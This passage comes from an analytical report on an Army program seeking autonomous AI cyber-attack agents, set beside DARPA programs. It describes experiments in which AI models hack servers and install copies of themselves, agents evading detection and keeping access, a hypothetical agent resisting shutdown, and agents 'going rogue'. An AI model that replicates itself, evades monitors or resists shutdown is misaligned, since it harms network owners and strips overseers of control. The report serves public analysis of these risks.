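The research group Palisade demonstrated this harder kind of copying in May 2026, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The group asked models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a complete working copy of an AI model there, and have that copy attack the next server. Three models from the Chinese Qwen family, which anyone can download, copied themselves this way. The largest succeeded in 6 to 19 percent of attempts, depending on the server's weakness, and the smallest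 reached 33 percent.

The most widely quoted figure from the experiment, 81 percent, is the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke in and installed a copy of Qwen. It does not measure self-copying, because Opus 4.6 is a closed model and had no access to its own weights. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a rise from 6 to 81 percent in one year. This is good evidence that models became better at hacking and installation, but not that the strongest ones could copy themselves.

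For a military mission, the chance of completing a whole chain of copies matters more than the chance that one copy succeeds. If each step had a 33 percent chance of success and only one try, three steps in a row would succeed about 4 percent of the time. At 81 percent per step, they would succeed about 53 percent of the time. Software that could retry would do better, although each failed attempt might alert a defender.

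Palisade's servers also had far more computing power than the devices in the Army's slides. The smallest Qwen model in the experiment has 27 billion parameters and ran on an A100, a powerful data-center processor. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up 54 gigabytes, which is too much for the memory of an ordinary laptop or an iPad and would take 72 minutes to send over a 100-megabit connection. Compressing the weights to 4 bits per parameter would reduce their size to 13.5 gigabytes and the transfer time to 18 minutes.

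Outside experts were cautious about what Palisade's experiment meant for real networks. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites a separate 2025 study that argued that a model's persistence, goals and access matter far more than whether it can start another copy. RepliBench, an earlier set of tests from the AI Security Institute, divided self-replication into obtaining the model, installing it on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to those machines. Palisade's experiment concentrated on the first two. ECHOTRIBBLE would not need to earn money, but it would need to keep its access for as long as a mission lasted.

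### Working offline

Zero Energy had no internet access, so the task shows that the models could attack a network without looking anything up online, but not that they could run inside an air-gapped system. GPT-6.2 Astra is a closed model that runs on data-center hardware, and the task did not require it to move onto the computers it attacked.

Such a mission can take a lot of computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, including both text the model read and text it wrote. The published accounts do not give the proportions. If the model wrote only one token in ten, a laptop generating 12 tokens per second would need about a week to write that much, plus time to read the rest. A laptop running at that speed would also be using a far smaller model, which might never reach the goal.

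Downloadable models are the most realistic basis for an offline agent, because a supplier can install them on its own hardware. Palisade's Qwen result shows that a fairly small one can carry out a simple attack. For harder attacks, these models trail the best closed ones. In its 2025 tests, the AI Security Institute found them 6 to 10 months behind on hacking, and later measured a narrower gap. It warned that these results did not predict whether downloadable models would match the more recent jumps in ability.

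If the older gap still held, a downloadable model would match GPT-6.2 Astra's November performance between May and September 2027. A prototype might be due around then if the Army signed a contract at the end of 2026. The first such models would probably be large enough to need a server, so they could run inside an isolated data center but not on an isolated laptop.

The US military seems willing to use them. US Cyber Command is building systems that let it switch between AI models from any vendor or country. In the April interview with Axios, Novotny said operators might want, for example, "an open-source made-in-China model". He was describing the whole command, not ECHOTRIBBLE, but the same approach would let a supplier replace the model in an offline tool as better ones appeared.

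### Staying unnoticed

This requirement has the least public evidence. AISI's April test didn't penalize models for actions that would have set off an alarm. In the December test, Zero Energy's computers had automated protection, and the models still reached their goal. But nobody was watching for alerts or trying to remove the intruder. Thesis9 points out that the test therefore doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access.

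One reason for doubt is that defenders would have had more than 15 hours, at the median, to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. Its speed alone would not distinguish it from a human attacker. Human attackers take about 11 hours on average from entering a network to first trying to control its central Windows accounts, according to 2025 figures from the security company Sophos. An agent that experiments as much as the Astra models did may produce more detectable activity than a person who already knows what to do, though no one has published a comparison.

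Irregular's tests include 22 short challenges in three areas, one of which is evasion. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. This is encouraging for a buyer, but "at least once" is a lenient standard for stealth, because an intruder who is caught may not get a second chance. Short challenges are also weak evidence that a system could stay hidden for weeks.

### Running a whole campaign

A March 2026 study of "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" examined all these abilities together. It defined such an agent as one that could run an operation by itself for weeks or months against well-defended targets, and at least match what ten experienced hackers could do with several months and up to $1 million. The study concluded that no AI system could yet do this. Models still struggled to plan over long periods, keep track of what they had done and recover from errors, though specially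 designed supporting software had helped them in some exercises.

The researchers also made a rough forecast based on the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. That length was about 80 minutes in mid-2025 and was doubling every eight months. At that pace, it would reach one working month in the second quarter of 2030. A similar calculation for software engineering tasks gave late 2028.

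That forecast soon looked too slow. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had already shortened its estimated doubling time to 4.7 months in February. The same calculation with that figure gives spring 2028 for hacking. The two doubling times are not fully comparable, because the newer one is for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

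Zero Energy also weakens part of the study's conclusion. The Astra models worked for many hours, tested ideas that failed and repaired their own tools, so recovery from errors is no longer an obvious gap. The study's concerns about stealth and keeping access for weeks still stand, because Zero Energy tested neither.

ECHOTRIBBLE would not need every ability on the researchers' list. Their agent might have to find and pay for its own computing power and resist being shut down, but the Army could supply the computers and money, and would want its software to stop when ordered. A useful military tool could therefore arrive well before the kind of agent the study describes. High reliability would still be important, because some steps in an attack allow only one attempt. In the study's example, raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent cut the length of software tasks OpenAI's GPT-5.2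 could finish from more than six and a half hours to 55 minutes.

### Attacks in which AI did most of the work

Attackers had used AI agents in real operations well before the Army's request. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which attackers used its Claude model against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

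That percentage describes how the attackers divided the work, not how often they succeeded. By Anthropic's account, people chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions in each operation, and only a few intrusions worked. Claude also sometimes reported useless login details. The campaign is good evidence that agents could do most of the work of hacking in 2025, but people directed it more than ECHOTRIBBLE's "minimal human oversight" suggests.

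It also relied on a model running on Anthropic's servers, so the company could study the activity and close the accounts. An Army tool built on a commercial service would be similarly visible to the vendor.

Russian military hackers used AI in a more limited way in 2025. Google reported that they had deployed malware in Ukraine that queried a language model for the commands to run. A state had therefore already put a language model in control of a program on other people's computers, though the model itself was hosted elsewhere.

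The July attack on Hugging Face involved far more agents and less human direction, but nobody had ordered it. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, so other models could already break into a real company's systems.

### What the US military has bought

The clearest public example of an American purchase is US Cyber Command's contract with Twenty, a start-up in Arlington, Virginia, that openly sells offensive hacking. Forbes' *The Pentagon Is Spending Millions On AI Hackers* reports, from federal records, that the contract is worth up to $12.6 million and that the Navy added a $240,000 research contract. Bloomberg's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025) gives the same maximum and says the aim is to help military hackers automate and speed up break-ins.

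Both reports date the Cyber Command deal to the summer of 2025, a year before the ECHOTRIBBLE event. *The Pentagon is spending millions of dollars on AI Hackers* (Griffin, 2026) may seem to give a later date because it repeats the Forbes article almost word for word, including phrases such as "this summer". The $12.6 million is a ceiling, so the military may have paid less.

It is unclear how much Twenty's software can do. On its website, the company advertised "automated, continuous operations across hundreds of targets simultaneously", which would go well beyond assisting a human hacker. No outside test of this claim is public. Twenty's job advertisements mentioned CrewAI, a free tool for coordinating several AI agents, so the company was at least planning to build software of this kind.

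In June 2026, Twenty raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, and chief executive Joseph Lin said the company was founded to "industrialize cyber warfare". The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn* reports that Twenty also claimed contracts with the military and intelligence agencies but declined to give details. A month later, Twenty's *America's First VC-Backed Cyber Warfare Startup Raises Additional $30M from Khosla Ventures* (2026) announced a valuation of $1.2 billion. The funding shows that investors expect the government to buy such tools, but it is weak evidence of whether the tools work.

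Twenty has not disclosed which AI its software uses. SiliconANGLE (2026) reasoned that the company's $138 million in total funding was too little to develop a leading general-purpose model, so it probably relies on other developers' models. If so, its products could improve whenever those models did, but they would depend on what the developers or licenses allowed.

The military was interested in using AI for cyber operations before today's language models existed. In 2020, Two Six Technologies received a $90 million contract for IKE, a project that uses AI to help people plan cyber operations. By 2024 the contract had grown to $190 million. The Forbes text that Griffin reproduces describes IKE mainly as an aid to human operators, although its AI could reportedly proceed with an attack if the chance of success was high. IKE is therefore closer to a planning system with some power to act than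 to software that moves through a network by itself.

None of these contracts shows that American forces have used an AI agent to attack an adversary without close human direction. Task Force Lexington's agents are in use, but mostly on the Defense Department's own network. Novotny told Axios that Cyber Command's operators were "very well set for what they need right now", but did not describe any operation. Such an operation could easily be kept secret. There is also no public evidence that Twenty or Two Six competed for ECHOTRIBBLE. Its chosen supplier has not been named, and its prototype has not appeared publicly.

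## How the program differs from DARPA's

ECHOTRIBBLE differs from the programs of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, mainly in purpose and schedule. DARPA pays for years of research, whereas ARCYBER wanted a prototype for its own use in about six months. In Gizmodo, Pearl cited the documents on CFIC's website as evidence that ECHOTRIBBLE "is not some top-secret DARPA initiative". That is accurate, since ARCYBER sponsors the project and anyone could read much of what it asked for. But DARPA's best-known cyber programs weren't secret either, although the remark implies that the agency usually keeps such work secret. DARPA published more about several of them than ARCYBER and CFIC have about ECHOTRIBBLE.

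### How DARPA seeks proposals

The United States created the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1958 in response to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite. Its task is to prevent such technological surprises and to create them for adversaries. *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), DARPA's slides for possible contractors, puts the agency's budget at $4.1 billion and lists an advantage in cyber operations as an aim. DARPA pays companies and universities to try ideas that may well fail, and hopes that the armed services or industry will adopt those that succeed.

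DARPA often chooses research projects through broad agency announcements, public notices that describe a research problem and invite proposals. Each bidder suggests its own solution, and the agency can fund several at once. It often holds an information day for bidders first.

DARPA also does secret work. Some of its programs receive tailored commercial advice, which the 2024 slides describe as "often classified". This suggests that some of those programs are classified too.

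### Plan X: software for planning and running attacks

DARPA announced Plan X in May 2012. *What is the Plan X program?*, published by DARPA, says the goal was to build platforms the military could use to "plan for, conduct, and assess cyberwarfare". Commanders would see a map of computer networks, build a mission plan on it and turn the plan into a script that software could run. The Washington Post reported a budget of $110 million over five years. Officials told the newspaper that the system would resemble an airplane flying on autopilot along a set route. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent would have to find at least part of its own route.

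Plan X supported cyberattacks, but DARPA excluded the weapons themselves. Threatpost's *DARPA Seeks Revolution, Not Evolution, in Cyberspace Capabilities* reported that DARPA would not fund "vulnerability analysis, command and control protocols, or end effects", where end effects are what an attack does to its target. ECHOTRIBBLE is a command and control framework meant to neutralize targets, so ARCYBER asked for something close to the last two items on that list.

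Defense Daily's *Goal Of DARPA's 'Plan X' Is To Make Cyber Warfare More Manageable* reports that Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, said Plan X aimed to make offensive cyber warfare more manageable. According to the Post's report, one goal was to be able to stop or reroute an attack before it damaged the wrong system, which experts said would be very hard to build. No such feature appears in the reported ECHOTRIBBLE text.

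DARPA was fairly open about Plan X. It posted a first notice in August 2012, and Nextgov's *Pentagon to bolster networks and cyberattack capabilities with 'Plan X'* (2012) described this as part of a Pentagon shift toward openly supporting infrastructure for cyberattacks. According to *Cyber experts engage on DARPA's Plan X* (2012), more than 350 people came to a two-day event in October. That was about eight times as many as attended the ECHOTRIBBLE event in Augusta. DARPA's full 52-page announcement, *Foundational Cyberwarfare (Plan X)* (2012), appeared on the federal contracting site on 21 November.

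SecurityWeek's *DARPA Opens the Door to 'Plan X' Proposals to Boost Cyberwar Capabilities* reported that DARPA planned a September workshop closed to the press and public, with one unclassified session and another only for people with at least a SECRET clearance. Bidders could therefore learn things about Plan X that readers of the announcement could not. The same may be true of ECHOTRIBBLE, although no outlet has reported a classified session in Augusta.

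### HACCS: the closest known parallel

A less famous DARPA program, Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS), had more in common with ECHOTRIBBLE. It began in 2018 and was meant to fight botnets, which are large groups of hijacked devices that an attacker controls together. DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems* describes software agents that would "autonomously navigate within botnet-conscripted networks, identify botnet implants, and neutralize them". An implant is the attacker's program on a hijacked device.

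The event summary for ECHOTRIBBLE uses the same three verbs in the same order, but they are common in military writing. DARPA intended to hand the HACCS technology to "operational partners", which could have included ARCYBER. However, there is no public evidence that ECHOTRIBBLE builds on HACCS.

HACCS had a defensive purpose, but its agents would have entered third parties' computers, even if the owners did not know about the infection. At an information day for bidders, someone asked whether real defense therefore required permission to attack. DARPA answered that legal authority was outside the program's technical scope (Keromytis, 2017, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems*).

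The agents were supposed to remove the implant and leave the device working. This made safety part of the research:

- By the last phase, DARPA wanted mathematical proof that 95 percent of the agents' code was correct.
- It also wanted formal verification of the rules that governed what an agent could do.
- An agent might stay on a device after its work, but only for a limited time.
- Stealth was "not a primary concern".

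The reported requirements for ECHOTRIBBLE include stealth but none of the other three. This is only moderate evidence of different priorities, because DARPA's slides were much more detailed than the short descriptions of ECHOTRIBBLE. The Army might also have put safety requirements in a document that no outlet has seen. The evidence for a difference over stealth is stronger, because both buyers addressed it.

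DARPA planned to keep development unclassified, but the teams assembling and testing the whole system would need some staff with top-secret clearances, and officials refused to disclose the program's budget. Defense One's *DARPA Wants Bots To Protect Us From Cyber Adversaries* (2017) covered the call for proposals when it appeared.

The following April, DARPA began naming contractors. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project* (2018) lists contracts of $7.9 million for Kudu Dynamics, $7.3 million for Sotera Defense Solutions and $6.5 million for Aarno Labs. Outsiders could see who was building agents that would enter other people's networks, and roughly what the government was paying them.

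### Two competitions for defensive software

In its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA asked teams to build machines that could stop attacks without human help. Its purpose was defensive, although the machines also had to find flaws in one another's software and show that an attacker could use them. DARPA held the final before an audience in Las Vegas, so this was probably the least secret of the programs discussed here.

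Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, applied newer AI to a similar problem. Over two years, they built systems to find, exploit and repair software flaws, with the goal of protecting critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service, DARPA concluded that AI agents could sometimes find and fix flaws in real open-source software faster than human teams. The finalists released their systems as open source.

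Both competitions are evidence that DARPA often works in public, but they are poor comparisons for ECHOTRIBBLE. Publishing a tool that repairs software helps its intended users, while publishing an offensive tool would let defenders study it and adversaries copy it. Some of the difference in openness therefore comes from the software's purpose rather than from which agency is in charge.

### DICE: control as a research problem

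On 10 June 2026, two weeks before the Augusta event, DARPA published a call for research on large groups of AI agents, under a program called *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*. Most current multi-agent systems rely on a central planner to assign tasks. DARPA considers this a weakness in war, because the whole group can fail if the planner fails or loses its connections. In DICE, the agents would divide the work among themselves, for example by bidding for tasks, and would offer a failed agent's task to the others.

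DARPA's planned tests, all in simulation, grow from 500 agents exchanging 5,000 messages to 100,000 agents exchanging a million. The Debrief's *DARPA Wants to Build an Army of 100,000 AI Agents* notes that DARPA's program page rules out developing or launching autonomous systems in the real world.

DARPA's main example for DICE is planning for a whole conflict, from obtaining raw materials to assessing damage after a battle. The program is not specifically for cyberattack or defense, and DARPA excluded test scenarios that deal only with cybersecurity. News reports about "DARPA's AI agents" are therefore not about ECHOTRIBBLE, even though both projects involve agents that must work when communications fail.

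In describing its DICE program, DARPA wrote that existing groups of agents "cannot reliably execute long-time-horizon missions" and often lose track of their roles over repeated exchanges. It also listed agents "going rogue" among the problems to solve. By the end of the second phase, planned for around January 2029, DARPA wants agents to keep to their roles for 1,000 steps while someone feeds them misleading information. The target for the last phase is 10,000 steps.

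In the same month, ARCYBER asked for a tool with minimal human oversight and wanted a prototype in six months. The contrast suggests that ARCYBER either expected to need much less from its agents or was more optimistic about them. The first explanation is plausible, because the software in the Army's worked example runs on only four devices, while DARPA's smallest test has 500 agents, and a fixed target leaves less room for confusion than planning a war does. DARPA also had a reason to stress the weaknesses of existing systems, since it does not fund small improvements to them. Still, an adversary could mislead four agents as well as 500, so both projects face the problem of keeping agents on task under attack.

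DARPA expects researchers to publish most of their results and code, and it plans to release the simulation too. Most of the work is unclassified. Some later test scenarios will contain controlled unclassified information, whose release the government restricts even though it isn't secret. Some contractors will also need DARPA's permission before they publish.

### ECHOTRIBBLE beside the DARPA programs

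| Program | Main purpose | Planned length | How the government pays | Known limits on openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | Planning and running attacks | Four years | Several contracts | A session for people with clearances |
| HACCS | Defense, inside other people's networks | Four years | Several procurement contracts | Total budget; some staff need clearances |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | Defense | About three years | Mainly prizes | None reported |
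| AI Cyber Challenge | Defense | Two years | Mainly prizes | None reported |
| DICE | Research on groups of agents | Three years | Several contracts or other agreements | Some test scenarios and results |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Mainly attack | Six months to a prototype | One contract, probably an other transaction agreement | Company, value and contract terms |

The four-year figure for Plan X comes from the November announcement, summarized in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA's Plan X program to define enabling technologies* (2012). The Post's five-year figure predates DARPA's request for proposals.

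The sponsor affects how soon anyone could use the software. If a DARPA program succeeds, an armed service must still decide to adopt the result, pay for it and make it reliable enough for ordinary users. ARCYBER would be both buyer and user, so it would not need to find a military customer. It would also be a less independent judge of the prototype, because it wanted the tool in the first place.

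The line between research and a finished tool is blurry. DARPA designed Plan X for military operators and wanted to demonstrate HACCS in military exercises, while an ECHOTRIBBLE prototype might need years of further work. The programs differ most in what each buyer initially requested. DARPA set research questions with measurable targets for each phase, whereas ARCYBER described a product.

The planned schedule for HACCS was eight times as long as ECHOTRIBBLE's. ARCYBER's shorter schedule could still be realistic, because AI agents improved greatly between 2017 and 2026 and a supplier could start with an existing model. But DARPA allowed time to test its agents in increasingly complicated networks, from 10 simulated layouts to 10,000. ARCYBER's supplier would have six months to build the tool and complete any testing the contract required.

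The two agencies differ least in the type of contract, since DICE allows prototype agreements under section 4022, the same law that ARCYBER would probably use. They differ more in the number of suppliers. DARPA plans to fund several DICE teams and drop some after they compete, so it can compare working software. ARCYBER chose one company from written proposals and online presentations, and has announced no plan to fund a second design.

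On disclosure, DARPA did better in two respects that would have helped outsiders judge ECHOTRIBBLE:

- **Answers to bidders.** DARPA approved its HACCS answers for public release and promised to post those for DICE online. The answers for ECHOTRIBBLE, which include the statement that it is mainly for offense, became known only through Biddle.
- **How it would choose.** DARPA listed its criteria for judging DICE proposals in order of importance. Nobody has published the criteria for ECHOTRIBBLE.

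ARCYBER's silence about the supplier is not yet unusual by DARPA's standards. DARPA posted *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* on 3 August 2017, and the first known contract followed eight months later, on 2 April 2018. In early December 2026, less than six months had passed since the Augusta event. If ARCYBER signs a contract and still does not name the company, it will be less open than DARPA was about HACCS.

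### Whether an open call means the work is not sensitive

By making the pages public, officials showed they were willing to let adversaries know the Army wanted this kind of software. They may have thought the general idea was obvious by 2026. The finished tool could still be classified, and the Army may still consider the project important.

The military had publicly asked for offensive software before ARCYBER did, although the AI agents were new. In 2012, according to Threatpost, an Air Force center posted a call for ways to "destroy, deny, degrade, disrupt" an adversary's use of cyberspace. That call was closer in purpose to ECHOTRIBBLE than DARPA's Plan X was, and it came from an armed service.

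A buyer also has practical reasons to publish a sensitive requirement. Many AI companies have few employees with security clearances, and a secret competition would exclude most of these companies. The Army could omit the most sensitive information from the call, such as which networks it wants to enter and which flaws it knows about, and share that information only with the company it chooses. The project could then become more secret as it advances, even if its importance has not changed.

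The comparison with DARPA is also biased, because it includes only programs that the agency chose to announce. DARPA or an intelligence agency could have a secret project much like ECHOTRIBBLE. In an answer prepared for reporters who asked what other offensive and defensive tools DARPA was developing, the Department of Defense (2012) wrote that it "does not discuss specific capability requirements in this area". Outsiders can say that ECHOTRIBBLE is less open than several announced DARPA programs, but not how it compares with American offensive projects as a whole.
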